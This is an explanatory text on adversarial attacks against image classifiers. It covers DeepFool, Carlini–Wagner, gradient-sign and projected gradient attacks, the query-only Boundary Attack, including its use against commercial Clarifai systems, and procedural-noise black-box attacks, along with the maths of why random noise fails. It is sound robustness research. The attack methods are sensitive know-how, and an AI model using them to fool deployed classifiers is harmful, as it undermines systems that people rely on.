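If an image has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the margin is 1, then the length of w is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1 and the L2 distance to the boundary is 1/1 = 1. To reach the boundary, the attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones. Each change lowers the margin by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1. A change of 0.01 is about two and a half steps out of 255. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks are vulnerable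 because tiny aligned changes add up in this way.

The smallest L∞ change has size f(x)/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Here that sum is 100, which again gives 0.01 per pixel. Both norms give the same perturbation because all the weights have the same size, unlike those of the three-pixel classifier. An attacker who wants to alter as few pixels as possible could change 100 of them by the full range from 0 to 1, which has the same effect on the margin but an L2 norm of 10 instead of 1.

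The formula doesn't include the limits on pixel values. A black pixel can't become darker, so if many pixels are already at a limit, the others have to change more.

### DeepFool: the same calculation, repeated

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended the linear formula to networks with curved boundaries. With two classes, the attack works like this:

1. Compute the margin f and its gradient at the current image.
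2. Treat f as linear with that gradient, and step to the point where it would reach zero.
3. If the label hasn't changed, repeat from the new image.
4. Multiply the total change by 1.02, because the steps often end almost exactly on the boundary.

Suppose the margin is 1 − d + 0.2d², where d is the L2 distance from the photograph. (For simplicity, the gradient always points along the same line.) The first step uses the linear calculation above, where a margin of 1 and a slope of −1 give a distance of 1. But the margin falls more slowly as d grows, so it is still positive after this step and the label hasn't changed yet.

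| | Distance travelled | Margin left | Slope there | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.333 |
| After step 2 | 1.333 | 0.022 | −0.467 | 0.048 |
| After step 3 | 1.381 | 0.0005 | | |

The extra 2% takes the image to 1.409, just across the true boundary at 1.382. As Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out, this iterative procedure is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. On real networks it typically took fewer than three steps.

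The method can also overshoot. If the margin is 1 − 0.5d − 0.5d², the boundary is at d = 1, but the slope at the photograph is only −0.5, so the first step goes to d = 2. The label has changed there, so DeepFool stops with a perturbation twice as long as necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each other class k by dividing the gap between the scores of k and the current class by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then steps towards the nearest class, which isn't always the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class that trails by 2 points with a gradient difference of length 4 is 0.5 away, while one that trails by 1 point with a gradient difference of length 1 is 1 away. Because DeepFool chooses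 the class, it works only as an untargeted attack, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes.

DeepFool's main advantage over L-BFGS was speed. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop and L-BFGS took more than 50. Their perturbations were almost the same size, at 2.3% and 2.4% of the image's L2 norm. DeepFool was fast enough for ImageNet, where its average perturbation was 0.27% of the image's norm for one network and 0.19% for another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image is enough to change the label, but their average perturbations are about 370 and 530 times smaller.

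### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty method and tested which penalty works best. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c · f(x + r)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Here f is the amount by which the strongest other logit exceeds the logit of the target class t, rather than a margin for the correct class. It falls to zero when the two logits are equal. The constant κ sets how far the target logit must exceed the others before the penalty stops falling, so a higher κ produces more confident mistakes. The distance measurements use κ = 0.

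The constant c now multiplies the label term instead of the distance, so the attacker wants the smallest c that works. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. Carlini and Wagner find a good c for each image by binary search, trying 20 values and running 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each value.

They keep pixels in range by writing the altered image as x + r = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w instead of r. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, each pixel stays between 0 and 1 for any w, and they don't have to clip pixels during optimisation.

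The choice of penalty mattered more than how the pixel range was handled. One of the seven candidates was the amount by which the target's probability falls short of one half. On the way from a photograph to an adversarial image, the target's logit rises roughly in a straight line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near the photograph. The search therefore needs an enormous c, about a million on average, to move at all, but once the curve steepens, a c of that size makes distance irrelevant. On MNIST with randomly chosen target digits, the search succeeded 55% of the time with this penalty and 100% of the time with the logit gap. Cross-entropy, which Szegedy and colleagues had used, also always succeeded, but its perturbations were 25% longer. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, although three others often failed completely in their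 results.

The L∞ and L0 norms need different methods. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient doesn't penalise a slightly smaller change to another pixel, and the search alternates between the two pixels. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ and lower τ by 10% each time all the changes are below it. For L0, they run the L2 attack, find the pixel whose change contributes least to the result, fix that pixel at its original value, and repeat until the attack fails. With random targets on MNIST, this left an average of 16 altered pixels. The earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues, which adds pixels to the altered set instead of removing them, needed at least 45.

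Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were so small that rounding pixel values to the steps of 1/255 used in an ordinary image file could undo the attack. They therefore repaired the rounded image by adjusting one value at a time, and counted a success only if the rounded image still fooled the classifier. They write that on ImageNet, changing the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to produce any desired label. Their averages support this only for the easiest label, which needed an L∞ change of 0.004, or one step. A random label needed 0.006, and the hardest of 100 labels needed 0.01.

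### Maximising the loss inside a budget

The fast gradient sign method applies the sign rule from the three-pixel example to the loss for the true label y:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss the network minimised in training, θ stands for its weights, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of J with respect to the pixels. In the 10,000-pixel example, ε = 0.01 moves the image exactly to the boundary.

For a two-class linear model, no other change within the limit increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They considered a change this large fair for MNIST because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits. At the same ε, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

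For a network, the method relies on one gradient, measured at the photograph, and that gradient can be a poor guide a full ε away. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps, measuring the gradient again each time:

xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)) ), starting from x₀ = x

The step size α is smaller than ε. After every step, clip keeps each pixel within ε of its value in the original photograph and between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.004, a pixel whose gradient stays positive has changed by 0.004 after one step, 0.008 after two and 0.01 after three, because clip removes the excess 0.002. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the pixel's value moves back the other way, which isn't possible with a single step.

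Projected gradient descent generalises this loop. After each step, it projects the result onto the budget by moving to the nearest image within it. For L∞, this is the clipping just described. For L2, it shortens any change longer than ε to length ε. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and often repeat the attack from several such points. Carlini and Wagner use the same name for clipping to the pixel range without a budget.

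A fixed-budget attack can also measure distance if the attacker tries different budgets and keeps the smallest one that works. Carlini and Wagner did this for the one-step and many-step versions, using a random wrong label as the target. The table gives the average L∞ change for the successful images, with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
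| Gradient sign, many steps | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.010 (99%) |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |

Repeating the step shrank the perturbations far more than switching from a fixed budget to a direct search for the minimum did. For the easiest wrong label on CIFAR-10, the many-step method found smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack (0.0078 against 0.0092), although Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks always found smaller ones.

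The one-step method can therefore make a network seem more robust than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found its perturbations 13 and 25 times larger than DeepFool's on two ImageNet networks. Part of that gap arose because they used one ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them, so most images were changed more than necessary. They also measured an L∞ attack in the L2 norm, which widened the gap. Measured in L∞, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the one-step perturbations were only two to three times larger. Even so, when they retrained a CIFAR-10 network on altered images, the one-step estimates overstated the improvement and did not show an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool's estimates did.

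Converting minimum distances to robust accuracy is simpler than the reverse. If a minimum-distance attack finds distances of 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for four photographs, two of the distances are above a budget of 0.015, so the robust accuracy at that budget is 50%. The same four distances give the robust accuracy at every other budget.

### Walking from noise to the photograph

All of these attacks start at or near the photograph and need gradients. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts far away and uses nothing but the label. It begins by drawing every pixel at random, and draws again if the network happens to give the noise the photograph's own label. It then repeats these steps:

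1. Take a small random step sideways that leaves the distance to the photograph unchanged.
2. Query the network. If it now gives the photograph's correct label, undo the step.
3. Otherwise, move slightly towards the photograph and query again. Undo this move if the correct label returns.

The image moves along the boundary, staying on the wrong side, and gets closer to the photograph. The attack adjusts the size of both its sideways steps and its steps towards the photograph. A smooth boundary is nearly flat close up, so about half of all small sideways steps stay on the wrong side. If far fewer than half do, the boundary is curving within the length of a step, so the attack shortens the step. The attack stops when even tiny steps towards the photograph fail.

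Brendel and colleagues report the median squared change per pixel value. Converted to L2 norms, assuming the standard input size for each ImageNet network, their results for untargeted attacks are:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 5.7 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
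| Boundary Attack | 1.7 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The Boundary Attack matched the gradient-based attacks without using gradients or probabilities, but it needed many more queries. On ResNet-50, it ran the network 1.2 million times per image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack used 16,000 forward passes and as many gradient computations, and DeepFool used 44 passes in all. Most of the Boundary Attack's queries go into the last small improvements, and it needs far fewer to find a change that is hard to see. *ADBA* (2024) describes a later attack of this type that uses fewer queries to compare two candidate directions, because it tests them at an approximate boundary distance instead of locating the boundary precisely along each.

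In Brendel and colleagues' tests, DeepFool found smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack on all three ImageNet networks. Carlini and Wagner had found the opposite on Inception-v3, with average distances of 0.32 for their attack and 0.91 for DeepFool. They used their own implementation of DeepFool, rounded their images to valid pixel values and reported means, which a few difficult photographs can raise. Brendel and colleagues reported medians and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with its default settings. Any of these differences could have reversed the order, so neither comparison settles which attack is better.

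Rounding also affects the smallest perturbations. On ResNet-50, an L2 norm of 0.12 is a change of about 0.08 of a brightness step per value, and saving the image in an ordinary file would round most of that change away.

Brendel and colleagues also used the attack to fool two commercial Clarifai systems, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, using only the name each system returned. Most of these images needed much larger changes, typically 8 to 25 brightness steps per value, and some had visible noise.

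The Boundary Attack connects the two kinds of adversarial image by moving from unrecognisable noise to a photograph that looks unaltered, and the network gives a wrong label at every point on the path. The noise isn't necessarily a fooling image, because the attack accepts any wrong label at any confidence. The label can also change along the way. The algorithm would allow an attacker to keep one label throughout by starting from a fooling image for "starfish" and accepting only steps that the network still labels "starfish", but the targeted runs that Brendel and colleagues report started from real photographs of the target class. In one, a picture of a dalmatian became a clear picture of a tiger cat after about 10,000 queries, and the network still labelled it a dalmatian.

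Carlini and Wagner connected the two kinds by applying their minimum-distance attacks to a completely black image. They looked for the smallest change that would make an MNIST network label it as each digit, and none of the resulting images was recognisable as a digit. When Papernot and colleagues had tried this with their weaker attack, a 0, 2, 3 and 5 were clearly visible, probably because a less efficient search changes the image more than necessary. With κ at 0, Carlini and Wagner's images only just receive their labels, so they too may lack the high confidence of a fooling image.

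### Combining attacks

No single attack finds the shortest perturbation for every image and network. In 2026 the strongest results come from running several attacks and keeping the shortest perturbation found for each image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) does this, choosing from seven minimum-distance attacks, all newer than DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. One of the seven, APGD-min, is the paper's own adaptation of a fixed-budget attack. It first estimates the distance to the boundary from the gradient, much as DeepFool does, and uses that estimate as its budget. Whenever it finds a wrong label, it shrinks the budget to just below the shortest distance so far, and otherwise it expands the budget. It therefore finds a minimum distance in a single run, without repeating the whole attack for each budget.

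To decide how many queries each attack should get, Scionis and colleagues recorded how quickly the attacks improved on 17 networks trained to resist perturbations. They repeatedly gave queries to whichever attack improved the most per query. For the L0 norm, most of the queries went to an attack called σ-zero, and for L1, most went to APGD-min. For L2 and L∞, they spread the queries over three or more attacks, many of them restarted from random points.

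Scionis and colleagues compared the combinations with AutoAttack, the standard set of fixed-budget attacks, on 13 other networks. With 12,000 queries per image, the L2 combination lowered measured robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet network, measured robust accuracy was 15.5% with the combination and 20.3% with AutoAttack. The L1 combination outperformed AutoAttack by an average of 0.6 points, but AutoAttack was 0.2 points stronger for L∞. They suggest that L∞ attacks are already close to their limit because researchers have used that norm the most.

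The L2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks even with 4,000 queries, though AutoAttack sometimes needed fewer, with as few as 372 per image on the weakest networks. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack weren't among the seven attacks, so these results don't show how much minimum-distance attacks have improved since 2016. All seven rely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that these attacks can't reliably test a defence that hides or distorts gradients.

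## What can random noise do to a classifier?

The attacks described so far all search for an image. Random noise needs no search, because a program draws every value at random without any information about the network. When researchers show a network an image of pure noise, the network may label it with high confidence. When they add noise to a photograph, however, the network usually still labels it correctly, even if the noise is many times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation.

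### An image made only of noise

Goodfellow and colleagues tested several classifiers on random noise, with each input value drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They used 10,000 noise inputs for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. A good classifier should give every class a low probability on these inputs, so they counted an error whenever any class received more than 0.5.

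| Classifier | Dataset | Error rate on noise | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, independent sigmoid outputs | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

A maxout network is a neural network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Softmax regression is a linear classifier followed by softmax, with no hidden layers.

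Softmax only partly explains these errors. With independent sigmoid outputs, the probabilities don't have to sum to one, so the network can give all ten digits a low probability. It still made an error on 68% of the noise inputs.

The size of the inputs also matters. In a linear classifier, doubling every input value doubles every gap between the logits (ignoring the constant terms). If the top logit is ahead of the other nine by 2, the confidence is 45%, which doesn't count as an error. Doubling the strength of the noise raises the lead to 4 and the confidence to 86%. An RBF (radial basis function) network has high confidence only near certain stored points. Noise is far from all of them, so the network made no errors, but Goodfellow and colleagues add that RBF units generalise poorly.

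The noise in this experiment was very strong. A typical sample has an L2 norm of 28, as large as that of a completely white image. MNIST pixel values lie between 0 and 1, but about half of the Gaussian values are negative and another sixth are above 1, so no ordinary image file could store such an input. The error rates might be lower for static with valid pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that models built from linear parts are "overwhelmingly likely" to process a random input incorrectly. That seems too strong for softmax regression, which had an error rate of about 60%.

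The errors were also concentrated in a few classes. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its MNIST errors "5" and none "8". On CIFAR-10, 49.7% of the errors were labelled "frog", and none were labelled as aeroplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. An attacker who needs a particular label therefore can't rely on pure noise.

In a separate experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues chose a target class and took one gradient step towards it from Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, a single attempt succeeded 24.7% of the time for "airplane", the hardest class, and 75.3% of the time on average. It always succeeded for "truck", a label that pure noise had never produced. These success rates aren't comparable with the error rates in the table, because they measure a directed attack that starts from noise. A maxout network trained to reject Gaussian noise reached a 0% error rate on that noise, but one gradient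 step from the noise could still fool the network.

### Static on newer networks

Later ImageNet classifiers did much better on pure noise. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested methods for rejecting out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data). The simplest method rejects an image if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 95% of real ImageNet photographs would pass. For one vision transformer and a ResNet-50, this threshold was 38%. They then counted how many of 400 synthetic images of each type passed, using ordinary image formats.

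The table gives the share of synthetic images that passed. In Rademacher noise, each value is chosen at random from two numbers. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and ImageNet-21K is a larger collection that includes the 1,000 competition classes.

| Network | Rademacher noise | Smooth noise | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
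| ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 0% | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| ConvNeXt, trained only on the 1,000 classes | 0% | 0.8% | 60.5% |

None of the three networks classified the Rademacher noise with high confidence, but one did so for most of the stripes. Regular patterns seem to be a bigger problem here than static, as they were for AlexNet in 2014. We can't tell exactly why the results are so much better than those of Goodfellow and colleagues, because the networks, the number of classes, the threshold and the range of the noise all differ.

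This is compatible with the finding of Gupta and colleagues that static easily fools a vision transformer. They write that high-confidence images are abundant in the noisy regions of its input space, but they found those images by searching, with thousands of queries per class. Such images can be common enough for a search to find even if a random draw almost never produces one.

Tests of pure noise on models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The closest result concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes earlier evidence that these models answer such questions confidently, and often correctly, even when they receive no image. Researchers call this a mirage. Many of the correct answers presumably come from clues in the question, so we can't infer from this result how the same models would label static.

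### Why added noise needs to be so large

Adding random noise to a photograph is a much weaker attack than a computed perturbation because most of the noise's effect cancels out. In the 10,000-pixel example from the previous section, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction lowered the margin by 0.0001 per pixel, or 1 in total. If the sign of each change is random instead, some changes lower the margin and others raise it. The sum of 10,000 random steps of 0.0001 is typically about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. Random noise of the same size therefore has about a hundredth of the effect, and half the time it moves the image away from the boundary.

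The shortest path from an image to a flat decision boundary runs along the weight vector w and has L2 length D.

1. Choose a random direction v of length 1. Moving a distance t along v brings the image closer to the boundary by t·cos θ, where θ is the angle between v and the shortest route.
2. The image reaches the boundary when t·cos θ = D, so t = D / cos θ. (If cos θ is negative, the boundary lies in the opposite direction.)
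3. In d dimensions, the squared components of v add up to 1. No dimension is special, so each squared component is 1/d on average.
4. Rotate the axes so that one of them points along w. The component of v on that axis is cos θ, and its typical size is 1/√d.
5. The typical distance along a random direction is therefore about √d · D.

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and the factor is about 55. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and the factor is about 388. The Boundary Attack's median perturbation for an ImageNet ResNet-50 had an L2 norm of 0.12. Multiplying that norm by 388 gives 47, a change of about 31 of the 255 steps per value, which is easy to see.

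The factor √d gives only a typical distance to the boundary along a random direction. If the boundary is flat, about 5% of random directions reach it within half that distance, and the median direction reaches it at about one and a half times that distance. A direction almost parallel to the boundary may reach it only much farther away.

### Boundaries that bend

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) that the √d rule also holds for curved boundaries if their curvature is small enough. To measure curvature, they take each point on the boundary between two classes and fit the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls along the whole boundary. A flat boundary allows infinitely large balls, so its curvature is zero.

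Curvature matters more for random noise than for a minimal perturbation, because random noise must move the image √d times as far to reach the boundary. Over that distance, a boundary with radius of curvature R can bend away from its tangent by about dD²/2R. If R is 5dD, the deviation is about a tenth of D, and the √d rule remains a good approximation.

For a single random direction, the theorem requires a radius of at least 5dD times a constant greater than 1. On CIFAR-10, a typical D of 0.13 gives a radius of about 2,000 even without the constant. The space of valid CIFAR-10 images is only 55 from corner to corner, so the theorem covers only boundaries that are almost flat across the whole space. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the rule could still hold for boundaries that bend more.

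What Fawzi and colleagues call semi-random noise can be much smaller than fully random noise and still fool the classifier, because the attacker chooses the most harmful combination of m random directions. The typical distance to the decision boundary is then √(d/m) times the shortest distance, so an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum.

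The paper tests this prediction on LeNet, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on two ImageNet networks. With m between d/4 and d/100, the measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. But even the smallest m on ImageNet was about 1,500 directions. For a single random direction, the paper reports no average, but it shows an example in which clearly visible noise changed the label of a cauliflower photograph to "artichoke". The experiments therefore support the √(d/m) rule well but don't directly test the √d rule for plain noise.

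The directions don't have to look random. Fawzi and colleagues also restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. The network labelled the altered photograph "pineapple", although the words were too faint to see.

### From errors in noise to the nearest boundary

Strong enough noise does cause many errors. In *HOLE* (2025), Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.5% to 63.0%, but reduced a ViT-B/16's only from 96.0% to 91.5%. Setting a tenth of the pixels to black or white lowered accuracy further, to 10.0% for the ResNet and 62.0% for the ViT. The ViT, a vision transformer, lost less accuracy in both tests, even though Gupta and colleagues found this type of network the easiest to fool with static. A network's accuracy on noisy photographs therefore doesn't predict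 how easily a search can make it accept an image with no object.

Vision-language models can also make confident errors when noise is added to an image. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) describes a photograph in which GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear. With more noise, the model described a blue blanket with 90% stated confidence, and with still more, it gave a hedged answer with 30% stated confidence. This is only one photograph, so it doesn't establish how common such errors are.

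Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the error rate in noise to estimate the distance to the nearest wrong label. For a linear classifier the relation is exact. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the image in all d dimensions, but only the movement towards the boundary matters, and this is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. An error occurs when it exceeds the distance D. If μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, then

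μ = Φ(−D/σ), or D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise itself is much longer. Its typical L2 norm is σ√d, which is about 5.5 on CIFAR-10. A network that correctly labels 99 of 100 noisy copies at a distance of 5.5 can therefore have an error 24 times closer to the photograph.

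The following figures are for the same flat boundary, 0.23 from a CIFAR-10 photograph, ignoring the limits on pixel values:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Typical L2 norm | Noisy copies across the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0042 | 0.23 | Practically none |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 0.0002% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 1% |
| 0.23 | 12.9 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 32% |

Random noise with a norm of 0.23, the same as the minimal perturbation, almost never changes the label, so a matched noise control usually produces few errors. When the norm is √d times the minimal distance, or 12.9, about one noisy copy in six crosses the boundary. If the boundary is flat, this share never exceeds 50%, because half of all noise moves the image away from the boundary.

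Ford and colleagues tested the relation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. Most results were close to the linear prediction, including those for networks trained on noisy images. A CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training differed most, and its errors were farther away than predicted. As with any attack, the measured distances are upper bounds on the distance to the nearest error.

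The prediction is less accurate for individual photographs. For one CIFAR-10 image, the search found an error at a distance of 0.159, about twice the predicted 0.081. For a photograph of a panda, the distance predicted from the noise errors labelled "miniature poodle" was 0.246. The search found that label at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found the label "indri" at 0.024. A gradient can find a small region that a few thousand noisy copies may all miss.

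### What follows from errors in noise

Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to prove that errors in noise make adversarial examples inevitable for noisy images, though their paper's title suggests a more general result. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of a photograph, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This holds for any boundary, however curved, and a flat boundary gives the largest possible median distance.

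If a classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error. To raise the median distance to 0.5, the classifier would need an error rate below about three in ten million. The theorem does not limit this distance for the original photograph, which could in principle be farther from every error than its noisy copies are. The experiments provide the evidence that original photographs also have nearby errors.

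Small changes to a noisy image can change its label even when they aren't designed to fool the classifier. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on noisy ImageNet photographs, and it correctly labelled 57% of a test set with very strong noise. Its accuracy was only 10% on the published version of the same test set, which stores the noisy images as compressed JPEG files. Compression changed one image's label from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine", though a person could hardly see the difference.

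Ford and colleagues also suggest measuring errors in noise as a check on new defences. They tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none reduced errors in Gaussian noise. However, adversarial training made an MNIST network more robust to small perturbations without improving its performance in noise, because the network's boundaries did not fit the linear model. Poor performance in noise is therefore a reason to suspect a defence, but it doesn't prove that the defence has failed.

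Errors on ordinary test images differ from errors in noise. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained networks on an artificial visual task with a known correct boundary and almost unlimited data. The networks' ordinary errors were mostly near that boundary, on images that were also harder for people. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Allowing only images that the task itself could produce reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. This fits the link between adversarial errors and errors in noise, but suggests that good accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to either.

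### Noise with a pattern

Procedural noise is noise that a program generates from a formula, usually for textures such as wood or clouds in computer graphics. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) used two types of procedural noise to fool ImageNet networks without using the networks' gradients.

Perlin noise starts with a grid that is much coarser than the pixels. The program gives each grid point a random direction, which makes the brightness rise on one side of the point and fall on the other, and then blends the four nearest grid points smoothly to get the value at each pixel. It can add finer copies of the pattern for more detail. Co and colleagues then put the result S through a sine function:

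G(x, y) = sin(2πφ · S(x, y))

The sine turns smooth hills into distinct bands, and a higher φ makes the bands thinner. The other parameters are the grid's horizontal and vertical spacing and the number of copies.

Gabor noise is the sum of many copies of a small striped patch placed at random points. Each patch is a cosine wave that fades out from its centre like a Gaussian bell curve. Four parameters set the patch's width, the spacing and angle of its stripes, and how many orientations the pattern combines.

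Co and colleagues generated 1,000 Gabor patterns and 1,000 Perlin patterns with random parameters, limiting the change to 16 of the 255 brightness steps. They compared these with 10,000 samples of plain noise that changed every value by the full 16 steps, up or down at random. They added each pattern and noise sample to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Inception v3 had an error rate of 22.3% on the original photographs. The median sample of plain noise raised the error rate to 27.0%, the median Gabor pattern to 49.1%, the median Perlin pattern to 57.7%, and the most effective Perlin pattern to 73.2%.

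The linear relation roughly predicts the small effect of plain noise. Changes of 16 steps have a standard deviation of 0.063. The Boundary Attack found a median distance to the boundary of 0.13 for an Inception v3 network, and at that distance about 2% of noisy copies should cross it. The error rate rose by more than this, 4.7 percentage points, but some photographs are much closer to a boundary than the median.

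An attacker who can try every pattern on each photograph succeeds even more often. The next table gives the share of photographs that the network labelled wrongly with at least one pattern or noise sample applied. These figures include photographs that the network got wrong before any change.

| Network | Perlin patterns | Gabor patterns | Plain noise | Original error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
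| VGG-19 | 98.3% | 97.7% | 57.1% | 29.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.3% | 96.2% | 55.7% | 25.9% |
| Inception v3 | 93.6% | 89.2% | 46.8% | 22.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 87.0% | 81.1% | 38.7% | 20.1% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on adversarial images from several networks | 79.4% | 72.7% | 37.5% | 20.1% |

Without the photographs that Inception v3 already got wrong, the Perlin patterns fooled it on about 92% and plain noise on about 32%.

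Co and colleagues also chose the parameters with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier queries to predict which parameters are worth trying next. The successful attacks then needed fewer than ten queries on average. The search can be this short because a pattern has only four parameters, whereas most attacks have to choose a value for every pixel.

In procedural noise, unlike plain noise, neighbouring pixels change together and form bands and edges. Convolutional networks learn to detect such features in their early layers, and some of the learned filters closely resemble Gabor patches. Co and colleagues suggest that the patterns disturb these low-level features, so that one pattern can affect many different photographs. The √d argument assumes that the direction of the noise is unrelated to the network's weights, so it doesn't apply here.

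The pattern isn't a minimal perturbation either. The program doesn't calculate it for a particular photograph or network, or minimise the change. On a 224 × 224 image, a pattern that uses the full 16 steps everywhere has an L2 norm of 24, about 200 times the Boundary Attack's median for ResNet-50. Co and colleagues add that broad patterns can be easier to see than fine ones of the same size.

A single pattern can also work on several networks. One Perlin pattern produced error rates of 86.7% on VGG-19, 77.4% on ResNet-50 and 73.2% on Inception v3, and even the network trained on adversarial images had an error rate of 45.9%. Researchers call a change that works on many photographs a universal perturbation, and procedural noise can produce one with little computation.

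The photographs ranged from ones that changed label under almost every pattern to ones that changed under almost none. The wrong label sometimes matched the pattern's texture, such as "brain coral" for Perlin noise or "window screen" for one Gabor pattern. But most patterns produced many different wrong labels, and for about 80% of the Perlin patterns, no single wrong label applied to more than 10% of the photographs. Procedural noise is therefore much better at causing misclassification than at producing a chosen label.

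## Why do both kinds of image work?

Most explanations of adversarial images apply to only one of the two kinds. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that both kinds work because neural networks behave too much like linear classifiers. A linear classifier's scores change a lot when many pixels each change slightly in the right direction, which would explain why small perturbations work. Its scores also keep growing as an image moves away from the training data, which would explain why unrecognisable images work.

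### Too linear

Researchers had earlier guessed that the cause was the opposite property, extreme nonlinearity in deep networks. In such a network, tiny pockets of wrong labels could lie scattered among the correctly labelled images, and ordinary test images would almost never land in one.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that linear classifiers are vulnerable too, although they have no such pockets. As in the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, tiny changes add up when they all push the score in the same direction. With n pixels and weights of average size m, such changes of size ε move the score by εmn, so their effect grows with n while their L∞ norm stays at ε.

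Designers keep deep networks close to linear because linear parts are easier to train. The most common unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Even S-shaped units usually operate on the middle part of their curve, which is almost straight.

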